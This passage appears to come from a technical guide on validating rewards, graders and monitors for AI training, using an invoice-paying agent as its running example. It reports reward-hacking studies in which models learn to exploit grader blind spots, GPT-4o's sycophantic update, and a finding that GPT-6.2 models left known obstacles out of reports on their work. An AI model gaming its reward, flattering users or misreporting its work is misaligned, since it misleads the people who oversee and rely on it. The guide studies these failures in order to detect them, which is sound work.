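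Finally, a fourth accountant spends half an hour, instead of two minutes, on each payment where the reward and the majority disagree. Some of these disagreements will come from the accountants' mistakes, some from an unclear definition, and the rest from faults in the reward. If most of those faults involve suppliers with new billing software, the company knows what to fix. The fourth accountant should also recheck some payments on which everyone agreed, because a well-disguised duplicate can get past the reward and all three accountants.

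### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest way to summarise the results is raw agreement, the share of cases on which two judges give the same verdict. Suppose the company compares the reward with the accountants' majority verdict on 1,000 payments drawn at random:

| | Accountants: right | Accountants: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gives a point | 975 | 15 | 990 |
| Reward gives no point | 5 | 5 | 10 |
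| Total | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |

The reward and the accountants agree on 980 payments, or 98%, but the reward gave full credit to 15 of the 20 wrong payments. A reward that gave a point to every payment would also agree with the accountants 98% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement *p*ₑ that two judges would reach by chance if each kept to their usual approval rate but chose the payments at random:

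κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here the reward approves 99% of payments and the accountants 98%. By chance, they would both approve 0.99 × 0.98 of the payments and both reject 0.01 × 0.02, which makes *p*ₑ 0.9704. Kappa is therefore 0.0096 / 0.0296, or 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The reward that approves everything has a kappa of exactly 0.

Both figures depend on the mix of payments. If half the sample were wrong payments and the reward's error rates on correct and wrong payments stayed the same, raw agreement would fall to 62% and kappa to 0.24. The reward's recall would still be 25%, because it withholds the point from one wrong payment in four. The company should report recall for each group of payments, along with any overall score.

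### How the experts' errors limit the study

Suppose each accountant reaches the right verdict on 90% of payments, and their mistakes are independent. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of payments. A perfect reward would agree with any one accountant on 90% of payments. If the company measures 90% agreement, it can't tell whether the reward is perfect or shares some of the accountant's mistakes.

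The majority of three accountants is a better standard because it is right 97.2% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for the three monitors earlier. A perfect reward would score 97.2% against it, and a reward could score higher only if its errors matched some of the majority's.

Real experts, like real monitors, share mistakes. If none of the three accountants opens the delivery record, they may all approve the same duplicates and agree perfectly, so high agreement doesn't establish that experts are right. Low agreement still limits how precisely a study can measure the reward.

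### Two medical studies

Doctors have tested automated graders in this way more thoroughly than accountants have. Zhao and colleagues asked AI systems to interpret real patients' laboratory reports. Physicians had written a list of criteria for each case, and an AI grader checked each answer against the list. To validate the grader, three physicians who had not helped write the criteria judged one model's answers to 159 cases, which involved 1,296 judgements.

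The grader's kappa against the majority of the three physicians was 0.861. The researchers also compared each physician with a standard formed from the other two, with a fourth physician settling their disagreements, and the average kappa was 0.810. The fourth physician acts much like a third vote, so the two standards are about equally demanding, and the grader did about as well as a physician.

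The physicians agreed least on evidence application, or whether an answer had correctly applied a medical rule to the patient. Their individual kappas on this ranged from 0.48 to 0.69, and the grader's was 0.697. Zhao and colleagues warn against concluding that the grader is better than physicians at this task, because the right verdict was often unclear.

The grader did worse than the average physician in only one of six categories, critical errors, such as altering a patient's test results. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two possible verdicts, was 0.906, against 0.930 for the average physician. The grader's confidence interval runs from 0.825 to 0.970, so the difference may be due to chance. A hospital would still want to know whether the difference is real before letting the grader work alone.

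Zhao and colleagues add that they validated the grader only on the laboratory cases, and that it may share biases with the models it grades. They support using it as an approximation under the criteria they tested, with physicians still needed to adjudicate, and they say that benchmark scores can't establish that a system is safe or helps patients. When they prompted two models for longer or shorter answers, scores rose by about 0.058, on a scale from 0 to 1, for every extra 1,000 characters. Some of that increase may reflect more useful content rather than bias. But if a developer used the score as a reward, training would probably produce longer answers even when patients didn't need them.

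*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI judge with three clinical experts on 108 answers about patients with cancer of the upper throat. The judge agreed with an expert 80.1% of the time on average, and the experts agreed with one another 84.0% of the time. These are raw agreement rates, with up to four possible verdicts per criterion, so they aren't comparable with Zhao and colleagues' kappas.

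Both figures were about 69% on whether the model had correctly assessed the patient's current condition. The judge matched the experts there mainly because the experts often disagreed with each other. It agreed with them most often on safety criteria, at 91%, but raw agreement can mislead here. Most answers met most of the safety criteria, so a judge that approved everything would also have agreed with the experts often.

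The published averages suggest that safety was one of the judge's weaker areas. On three of the five types of criteria, the judge's agreement with the experts was within about a point of the experts' agreement with one another. Nearly all of the overall gap must therefore come from the other two types, which cover safety and claims that the patient's record didn't support. These were also the types on which the experts agreed with one another most. If the reviewed answers had the same mix of criteria as the full benchmark, the experts agreed with one another on these two types about 97% of the time, and the judge agreed with the experts about 89% of the time.

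### Whether agreement predicts the result of training

A company may have several candidate rewards and want to choose one without paying for a full training run with each. Developers of language models usually compare reward models on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts for which people or programs have identified the best response. A reward model's accuracy is the share of prompts on which it gives that response the highest score. Training can break the reward model's agreement with these judgements, as the previous section explained, and several experiments have measured how well accuracy still predicts the results of training.

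Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same human preferences, after reversing a different share of the preferences for each. They then treated each model in turn as the truth and the other nine as imperfect rewards. Accuracy correlated at 0.75 with the results of best-of-*n* sampling and at 0.61 with the results of PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. For PPO, the most predictive test sets paired very good responses with middling ones, presumably because strong training leaves few bad responses to rank.

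In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes as the final standard. They took nine popular reward models that had done well on RewardBench, then the main benchmark, and used each to train a copy of the same language model. Users of a public website compared the copies' answers without knowing which was which and cast 12,190 votes. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original model, although within the margin of error. Among these strong reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results in the vote.

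Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's score in its weakest categories predicted the votes better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Their explanation is that training can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. For the same reason, the company should choose the reward with the best recall on its worst group of payments, even if another has higher average recall.

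*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark built from mostly new prompts. For 113 reward models, scores on the benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the results of best-of-*n* sampling, but they predicted the results of training much less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models in PPO. Among those that suited the model being trained, scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good results. When the reward model came from a different line of models, or had learned from a different kind of prompt, results dropped sharply, and some of the highest scorers hardly helped. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model for their own system instead of downloading the model itself.

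More recent theory helps explain why accuracy is an unreliable guide. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, note that accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, although errors affect training in different ways. In a simplified model of training with a single prompt, they found that an error about an output the system hardly ever produces has almost no effect. But for this guarantee to hold over longer training, the output must be exponentially rarer, so an error that has little effect in a short run may matter in a long one.

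Some errors in a reward can even help training. Suppose the invoice agent can pass any awkward invoice to a clerk, and the accountants consider this worth half a point. If the agent initially does this far more often than it resolves such invoices itself, a half-point reward can keep it doing so for a very long time. A reward that gave nothing for passing invoices on would agree less well with the accountants but might produce a better agent. Shang and colleagues designed accuracy measures that account for how much harm each error does. These usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

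The relationship is stronger in some fields. *RoboReward* (2026) reports a strong correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the results of training in simulated robot tasks, perhaps because people can define success at moving an object more precisely than they can define a good answer. Paying invoices falls between the two, because a ledger can show whether a payment is a duplicate but not whether the agent was right to pay a disputed bill.

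### Where expert judgement runs out

Experts sometimes disagree because they want different things. One accountant may prefer to pay small suppliers early, while another holds every payment until it is due. Averaging their verdicts would produce a policy that neither supports. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow the preferences of individual people. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation of only 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-*n* sampling and 0.37 with their ranking after PPO. Two older benchmarks adapted for the same purpose had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. The company can avoid some of these disagreements by having its managers decide when to pay suppliers and asking the accountants only whether the agent followed that decision.

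Experts' time is also expensive. For *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), 141 physicians put together 2,500 medical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria, and a second physician reviewed every case. Physicians then answered 285 of the cases, and other physicians scored the answers. On average, the answers met 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%.

Eleven AI models met between 40% and 52% of the criteria, but an AI grader scored their answers, so the figures don't show that the models outperformed the physicians. The figures do suggest that when experts list everything a good answer could contain, they list far more than experts include in practice. A reward based on such a list may favour exhaustive answers over the short, well-chosen ones a busy physician would give.

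Some work takes so long to check that evaluators are tempted to automate the checking. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animated advertisements, and human evaluators decide whether a paying client would accept the result. As the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes, its developers built an AI judge that opens the files and inspects the work. They tuned it on earlier agents until its overall acceptance rate matched the human rate of about 3%. They then tried it on two newer models:

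| Model | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. A company could use a grader like this to choose between two agents, but the grader would badly overestimate how much of either agent's work was acceptable. The tuning had fitted the judge to the kind of work that older agents produced, and it stopped being accurate when the work improved.

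In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. To discover this, an evaluator has to open the 3D file in the right program, and the Center for AI Safety explains that AI judges are still poor at operating such software. A human expert in a hurry could also miss the flaws by looking only at the picture.

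Experts who rely on an agent's own account of its work face a version of this problem that is getting worse. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that its two GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. The accountants, like the monitor, should therefore work from the company's records rather than the agent's explanation.

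Staff at Epoch AI, a research group, grade AI models on tasks they normally do themselves, such as graphic design and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that they apply the standard they expect of human work. This takes more effort than running an ordinary benchmark, but the results are closer to what an employer needs to know.

In October, Hong and colleagues reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

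Using an AI model to do the grading would save the staff's time but could introduce a bias. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that language models acting as graders tend to favour their own output. If a copy of the model that runs the invoice agent did the grading instead of the company's accountants, it might well approve the payments for the same reasons the agent made them.

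### Helping experts to judge

The best-measured remedy is to break a judgement into smaller parts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), at Google Research, built RubricsTree, a grader for AI health assistants. It selects the relevant questions from more than 100 yes-or-no checks instead of asking for an overall score. Experts developed the checks after reviewing 4,000 users' queries. A separate panel of six experts judged the same answers as RubricsTree. RubricsTree's agreement with the panel, measured by kappa, was 0.787, compared with 0.431 for a grader that applied general principles.

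The improvement was uneven. Kappa was a perfect 1.0 for questions about the user's health data but 0.657 for explanations, which are harder to reduce to yes or no. Zhao and colleagues also broke their cases into small criteria, but their physicians still disagreed about applying evidence. Dividing up a question helps when the parts are easier than the whole, but some parts may be just as hard.

For an invoice, the checks might be whether the supplier is approved, the amount matches the order, the goods arrived, and the company has already paid for that delivery. An accountant could answer each in seconds. If the company left the last check off the list, it could pay for the same delivery twice even when the reward matched the accountants' answers on every other check. The half-hour reviews of individual payments are one way to find missing checks.

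A second remedy is to have an AI critic look for faults and point the expert to them. The critic might report that invoice 4417 appears to bill for a delivery already paid under invoice 4402. The accountant can confirm this in a minute, but finding the match unaided could take much longer. The critic's list needs to be short, though. In Liu and Yang's audits of stroke models, the AI auditor found nearly all the planted flaws but also reported hundreds of trivial ones.

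The Center for AI Safety instead has a critic review the agent's work as a demanding client would, and the agent revises until the critic accepts the work or the money runs out. The Center reports that this improves the work. But the finished work has few faults left that the critic can detect, so evaluators need a different critic, or a person, to judge the result.

Another proposal is debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite verdicts and the expert decides between them. An expert should find it easier to recognise a good objection than to think of one. If one model argues that invoice 4417 is for a new order, the other can challenge it to produce a second delivery record, and the accountant only has to check whether that record exists. Debate depends on at least one of the models noticing the fault, and two copies of the same model may both miss it. It also works less well when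 no document can settle the matter, as in the dispute over the deposit, where the expert might side with the more persuasive model even if it is wrong.

The company can also check outcomes three months later by asking a random selection of suppliers for statements of account. These list every payment received and would show most duplicates as money owed back to the company. The company has to request them because relying on complaints, which are also real outcomes, would reproduce the fault in the reward. In those three months the agent will have made another 900,000 payments, so the statements come too late to prevent the losses. But they can reveal duplicates that all three accountants passed, which measuring agreement among the accountants could not.

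## Checking the reward again under training

Training can lead the invoice agent to make kinds of payments that the accountants have never judged, so a reward that matched their judgments before training may stop matching them even though nobody has changed it.

### The same grader after 100 steps

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured how quickly this can happen. Wang trained small language models on school arithmetic problems, using rewards from a grader, a second model that saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer. The grader stayed the same throughout each run. At the start, a 7-billion-parameter grader accepted 22% of the wrong answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Between steps 101 and 150 of training, it accepted 54%. With a 3-billion-parameter grader, the figure rose from 36% to 78%. In one accepted answer, the model correctly worked out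 that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

The model's accuracy on new problems stayed at about 60% with both graders. When Wang rewarded the same model for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by about five percentage points, so it could improve. Validating the larger grader before training would have correctly shown that it accepted about one in five wrong answers, but that figure was out of date within 100 steps.

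Training doesn't always do this. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a model on harder maths problems, using a much larger grader whose scores they had adjusted to match the real chance of a correct answer. The model's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost exactly what it reached when they trained it on the answer key. The grader showed no sign of becoming less reliable over 100 steps. But when they trained only on problems the model had mostly failed, the grader gave its answers an average 28% chance of being right, and only 17% were. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the grader, and 100 steps is a short run. Still, the two experiments suggest that a company can't tell in advance whether its grader will be reliable, and has to measure this during training.

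### Fixing the question and testing offline

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a four-stage protocol for rechecking the reward during training, developed while training chat models to refuse harmful requests. The main grader was Jev, a commercial model that returns only the probability that a response is harmful. The reward for a response to a harmful prompt was 1 minus that probability. When the probability is not close to 0 or 1, a developer can send the response to a stronger grader. A confident miss is a harmful response that Jev scores as very unlikely to be harmful, so it never reaches the stronger grader.

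In the first stage, before training, Lee and colleagues fixed the wording of the question put to Jev and the confidence level at which Jev's verdict would be accepted without a second opinion. They chose the lowest level at which at least 95% of the verdicts at or above it were right on 100 responses that people had labelled. This level was 0.93, so a response passes without a second opinion if Jev's estimate of the chance of harm is 7% or less.

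In the second stage, they tested Jev on a larger set of human-labelled responses to see whether it tended to pass harmful responses or flag harmless ones. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses, or 11%, and never confidently flagged a harmless one. When a grader errs in only one direction, training can exploit only that kind of mistake, so the next stage has to look for it in particular.

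Raising the threshold to 0.99 would have cut the confident misses to 1.9% of the harmful responses, but Jev would have referred 63% of all responses to the stronger grader. A different grader would have missed many of the same responses. Lee and colleagues gave the responses to two open safety classifiers, set to refer the same share of cases as Jev. One missed 15 of Jev's 30 confident misses and the other missed 16. If the errors had been independent, the overlap would have been about three.

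Graders make the same mistakes in other fields too. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared Jev with language models from three companies on nine sets of human-marked work, including essays and chemistry answers. On the errors Jev made most confidently, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated the error, compared with about 50% expected if the verdicts were independent. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated the errors. Even with ideal thresholds, referring Jev's uncertain cases to one of the cheaper models raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single grader.

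Some of this overlap may arise because the graders share a standard rather than because they miss the same things. On most of the rating scales, Jev and the language models all gave lower marks than the human raters, perhaps because the raters followed unwritten conventions. Either way, a company that trains on such a grader has the same problem, because a second grader of the same kind will rarely contradict the first.

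### The share and the amount of passed harm

The third stage is to train the system on the grader's scores and check how much of the remaining harm the grader passes. Lee and colleagues use two measures, both based on the number of confident misses. The share of passed harm is that number divided by the number of harmful responses, and the amount is that number divided by the number of all responses to harmful prompts.

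Suppose the company trains its invoice agent with a grader like Jev. In an early batch of 10,000 payments, 500 are wrong and the grader confidently passes 50 of them. The run might then end in either of two ways:

| | Wrong payments | Confidently passed | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 500 | 50 | 10% | 0.5% |
| Late, concentration | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.3% |
| Late, escape | 100 | 80 | 80% | 0.8% |

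Under concentration, the share has tripled but the company is better off. Training reduced both the mistakes that the grader could detect and the ones it couldn't, but it reduced the first kind faster. Under escape, the agent has learned to make more of the mistakes that the grader passes. The company can't tell the two cases apart by counting the wrong payments that the grader doesn't confidently pass. That count falls from 450 to 70 under concentration and to 20 under escape, which makes the worse agent look better.

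Both measures require knowing which outputs are harmful. Lee and colleagues used two other AI models as reference graders, which scored the training outputs but had no effect on the reward. They compared the first 50 steps of each run with steps 150 to 299. A run passes if passed harm has clearly fallen, meaning the whole 95% confidence interval for the change is below zero. The reward fails if the whole interval is above zero. Human reviewers examine any run whose interval includes zero, and any run in which the second reference grader finds a clear rise.

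### What happened in training

Lee and colleagues did 11 runs with Jev's probability as the reward, on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. By their main reference grader, the amount of passed harm fell in all 11 runs. The fall was clear enough to pass in seven, and the other four needed a human audit. In their main run, the amount fell from 1.48% to 0.54% but the share rose from 14.3% to 18.1%, so anyone who looked only at the share would have rejected a reward that was working.

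A yes-or-no version of the same reward, which gave one point if Jev put the chance of harm below 50% and nothing otherwise, failed. Passed harm rose from 2.4% to 3.9% in one run and from 2.0% to 3.7% in the other. Yet both trained models were less likely than the original to comply with the harmful requests in a standard benchmark, so anyone checking only that benchmark would have approved this reward.

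The form of the reward probably matters because the model learns from differences in score between responses to the same prompt. It writes eight responses to each prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If all eight get the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt. This happened for 92% of harmful prompts with the yes-or-no reward, against 70 to 75% with the probability reward. The probability reward also distinguishes a response with a 40% chance of being harmful from one with a 5% chance, while the yes-or-no reward gives both a full point. The invoice agent's original reward, one point for each payment that draws no complaint, is equally coarse.

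Another pair of runs showed why the protocol needs two reference graders. Lee and colleagues replaced Jev with WildGuard, one of the open classifiers. The main reference grader found almost no change in the amount of passed harm, but the second found an increase in both runs. The increase was clear in one of them, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the responses behind this increase opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. The main reference grader labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe. Nobody audited these runs, so it isn't certain that the second grader was right.

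### The human audit

In the fourth stage, people label outputs from the end of training. Two annotators judged 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two runs. Sixty were responses that Jev had confidently passed but the main reference grader had flagged as unsafe or controversial. The annotators' final label was "harmful" for only 13.3% of those 60, so the reference grader had greatly overstated how many harmful responses Jev was passing.

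Across the whole sample, the grader confidently passed ten responses that the final label classed as harmful. GPT-4o mini, the stronger grader that Lee and colleagues had used for uncertain cases, caught none of them. Two much more capable models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both caught the same one and missed the other nine. A company therefore can't assume that a better model will find what its grader misses, even if it pays for that model to check every output.

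The ten labels are uncertain. The annotators' kappa was only 0.21, and the two never agreed that a confident miss was harmful. In some of these cases, the AI models may have been right and the final label wrong. Lee and colleagues conclude that the shared blind spot seems to be in cases where people also find the boundary unclear. Duplicate payments would be easier to audit, since a delivery record can settle most disagreements.

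The protocol has had only a limited trial. Lee and colleagues fixed the threshold rule in advance but drew the other criteria from the same runs, so the seven passes don't show that the criteria would separate good rewards from bad ones elsewhere. Most settings had only two runs, the models were small by current standards, and each response was a single chat reply. The audit covered two of the four runs that needed one. It also looked only at the end of training, so it shows how many confident misses remained but not whether they had become more common.

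A reward can also reduce passed harm and still make the system worse. With Jev's probability as the reward, passed harm fell in both runs on the Qwen model, but the model became far too cautious. It refused 18% of a set of borderline prompts before training, 48% after one run and 77% after the other. An invoice agent that held every invoice would never pay a duplicate and would score perfectly on both of Lee and colleagues' measures. The company needs to track wrongly held invoices in the same way.

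### Planting a bias to see when hacking starts

For open-ended work, developers often give the grader a rubric, a written list of criteria, and train on the resulting score. Reward hacking is hard to study in this kind of training because nobody knows the true quality of each output or which of the grader's biases the model exploits. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this problem by deliberately adding a bias to the grader.

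The researchers used two graders. One scored each response against the rubric. The other checked only for a planted feature, such as a particular word, a reassuring closing phrase, praise for the response itself or a fixed three-part layout, and added a half-point bonus if it found one. The model trained on the total, while the researchers tracked the two scores separately. They dated the start of hacking to the step at which the bonus made up a noticeable part of the average reward and the feature was common among the highest-scoring responses. Because any exact cut-off would be arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations of cut-offs and used the most frequent result.

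The model hacked the reward in six of eight settings. The hacking began between steps 68 and 116 when the planted feature was a word or a closing phrase, but only at steps 460 and 478 when it was self-praise. The model adopted features earlier if they already tended to appear in good responses, probably because training was already reinforcing those responses. Developers who checked for self-praise at step 400 and found none would have been right, but they could have inferred little from that result about step 500.

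The researchers also had to show that the grader without the bonus was a fair standard. Two of them scored the responses from 24 sampled training steps against the same rubrics, and their scores differed from the grader's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. A grader that accurate can detect a large fall in quality but could miss a small one. Separately, five of the researchers looked for the planted features in 120 responses without knowing which stage of training each came from, and all five agreed on 71% of the responses.

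An auditor can find this kind of hacking from outputs alone. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that read the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It detected the hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of when the hacking began was off by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that judged each step's samples separately missed three of the six.

People could use the agent's method too. The agent compared early and late outputs to find a suspicious habit, counted how often the habit appeared at points in between, and then examined the period when it became common. The planted features were all fairly easy to spot once someone compared outputs over time, so the method may work less well on subtler faults.

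### When the grader is right and the rubric is wrong

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied errors that nobody had planted. They trained a model to answer medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong grader, and compared each grader's verdicts with those of a panel of three leading AI models. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria.

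Every 25 steps, the three-member panel checked the criteria for which the weak grader had just started giving the model credit. In medicine, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% by the end. The model's score on an independent medical benchmark peaked at step 200, and the model then lost a quarter of its gain while the weak grader's reward kept rising. With the strong grader, the panel rejected between 15% and 21% of new credits in medicine, with no upward trend.

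The strong grader didn't solve the whole problem. When the panel judged by the rubric, it preferred the trained model's medical answer to the original model's on 86% of prompts. When it judged the same answers without the rubric, it preferred the original model's on 78%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded them for avoiding something. After training, the model's answers were longer and contained more false claims.

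Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against human experts on individual criteria, so the evidence for its overall preferences is weaker. The result still suggests that some of the company's accountants in the human audit should judge the late payments without the checklist used for the reward.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In 2025, OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, after its own expert testers had noticed something wrong. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added, among other changes, a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily) in check.

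Before the release, the new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process had no test for it. OpenAI chose the test and trial results over the expert testers' impressions and released the update.

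The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it was clear that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

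The user trial was a poor check because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to do well. OpenAI's standard tests didn't depend on users' approval, but none measured sycophancy. Only the expert testers had sensed that something was wrong.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when they are hard to measure and user trials look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release.

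The case supports giving experts the power to delay a release, especially when the other evidence comes from the same source as the reward. It doesn't show how often they would use that power wrongly, because OpenAI didn't report in either of its two accounts how many harmless updates had also felt off to someone. Making the hold temporary would limit the harm from a mistaken objection. Suppose an accountant dislikes how the retrained invoice agent handles repeat bills but can't say exactly why. The company could delay the release for a week, have the accountants examine a few hundred repeat bills, and require whoever approves the release to answer the objection in writing. A week's delay is minor compared with having to recover money from suppliers, and the examination may turn a vague impression into a reusable test.

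### What to check again after a change

Lee and colleagues include a rule for changes to the grader. If the supplier releases a new version, the developers repeat the offline tests, confirm that the old threshold still meets the 95% rule, and repeat the training stage with the new version. If they switch to a different grader, they repeat all four stages.

They had to apply this rule when Jev was updated during their study. Rescoring all 4,324 offline responses cost 14 cents. The new version had 29 confident misses and still no confident false alarms. The old threshold still met the rule, so they kept it. Choosing a new threshold would have lowered it to 0.86 because of just one or two responses. The runs with the new version also used a different model, so they don't isolate the effect of the update.

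Changes to the rest of the system can matter just as much. OpenAI thought each part of the GPT-4o update was beneficial by itself, and the trouble apparently came from combining them. A later case shows that a faulty reward can still affect models after developers remove it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models had started to mention goblins and gremlins so often. A reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality had favoured answers that contained such words. The habit spread to answers outside that setting, and some of those answers became training data for later models. OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training and picked up the habit too.

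The first two rows of this table follow Lee and colleagues' rule. The others extend it to changes that the rule doesn't cover, based on the cases above:

| What changes | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A new version of the same grader | Offline tests, the old threshold, and a training run with the new version |
| A different grader | All four stages |
| The wording of the question or rubric | All four stages, with some experts judging without the rubric |
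| A new reward signal, or new weights for existing ones | A training run with all the changes combined, then a human audit |
| More training, or a new underlying model | The share and amount of passed harm throughout the run, then a human audit |
| A new use, such as invoices from another country | Offline tests on newly labelled examples, then a human audit of the system's outputs in that use |
| The removal of a faulty reward | Training data and later models, for traces of the old behaviour |

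The company can follow such a rule only if it knows what has changed. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends keeping a dated version of every rubric, prompt and threshold along with the grader, because each is part of the reward.

Some changes happen outside the company, such as several suppliers replacing their billing software in the same month, and nobody may think to report them. The survey therefore also recommends watching for shifts in the distribution of scores, growing disagreement between graders, and outputs that earn unusually high rewards with little independent support. A blind spot shared by all the graders may produce none of these signs, so the accountants should also audit a fresh sample of payments at regular intervals, even when nothing seems to have changed.

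## How a circuit breaker decides to trip

Between audits, the invoice agent keeps making 10,000 payments a day. A circuit breaker can stop it before anyone notices a problem, but the company must first choose what the breaker measures, the limit at which it trips and the conditions for starting again.

### Running, stopped and on trial

Software engineers took the idea of a circuit breaker from electrical wiring. In *Circuit Breaker*, Fowler (2014) credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with popularising it. When one program calls another over a network, it may wait a long time for an answer that never comes. If enough calls are waiting, the first program runs out of resources and fails too, and the failure can spread to other programs. A breaker sits between the two programs, counts the failed calls and cuts the connection when there are too many.

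Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern*, a guide for programmers, describes three conditions:

| Condition | What the breaker does | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Running ("closed") | Passes every call and counts failures | Too many failures within a set time, which stops the calls |
| Stopped ("open") | Rejects every call at once | A timer runs out, which starts a trial |
| Trial ("half-open") | Passes a few calls | Enough successes in a row, which restore normal running, or one failure, which stops the calls again |

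The names in brackets come from electricity, where current flows only through a closed circuit. (The 2024 training method of the same name, which acts inside a model, is a different thing.)

Resetting a circuit breaker on a timer makes sense for an overloaded server, which often recovers if callers stop sending requests for a while. An invoice agent that has learned to pay duplicates will still pay them after an hour's pause, so a person should decide when to reset its breaker.

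### One event, or several in an hour

A single event can be bad enough to justify a stop. For the company, this might be a payment of more than £1 million, or any payment to a bank account that isn't on its supplier list. Stopping after one event works well if that event almost never happens legitimately. It doesn't work for ordinary £500 duplicate payments, because the agent makes a few of those every day.

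For these, the company can set the breaker to trip after a certain number, such as five duplicates to the same supplier within an hour. Without the time window, occasional mistakes would add up over months and eventually trip the breaker for no good reason. Different faults can also have different limits. Fowler suggests that a program might tolerate ten calls that time out but only three that fail to connect.

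A breaker can also use a failure rate. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Policy Fine-tuning Best Practice* (2025) describes a widely used tool that by default trips when 10% of the calls in a 30-second period fail, provided there were at least 100. It recommends starting at 50% to avoid tripping over brief problems. These settings are meant to detect a service that has broken down. Even at 10%, the invoice agent could make nearly 1,000 wrong payments a day without tripping the breaker.

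The breaker requires a minimum number of calls because a rate based on very few is unreliable, but this minimum also leaves a gap. If the company's rule requires 100 payments in an hour and the agent makes only 40 on a Sunday evening, the breaker can't trip even if all 40 are wrong. Microsoft's engineers advise checking how often there is enough traffic to meet the minimum, and they aim for more than half the time. For payments, that would leave many hours unprotected.

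### Adding up small excesses

Suppose the agent's errors rise from 10 a day to 20. No single payment stands out, and 20 is not an outrageous number for one bad day. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a standard method in industrial quality control, detects this sort of change by carrying each day's excess over to the next:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is the number of wrong payments on day *t*, and *k* is an allowance, usually set about halfway between the normal level and the level the company wants to catch. The breaker trips when *S* reaches a limit *h*. On a good day *S* falls, but never below zero, so a long run of good days can't hide a later problem.

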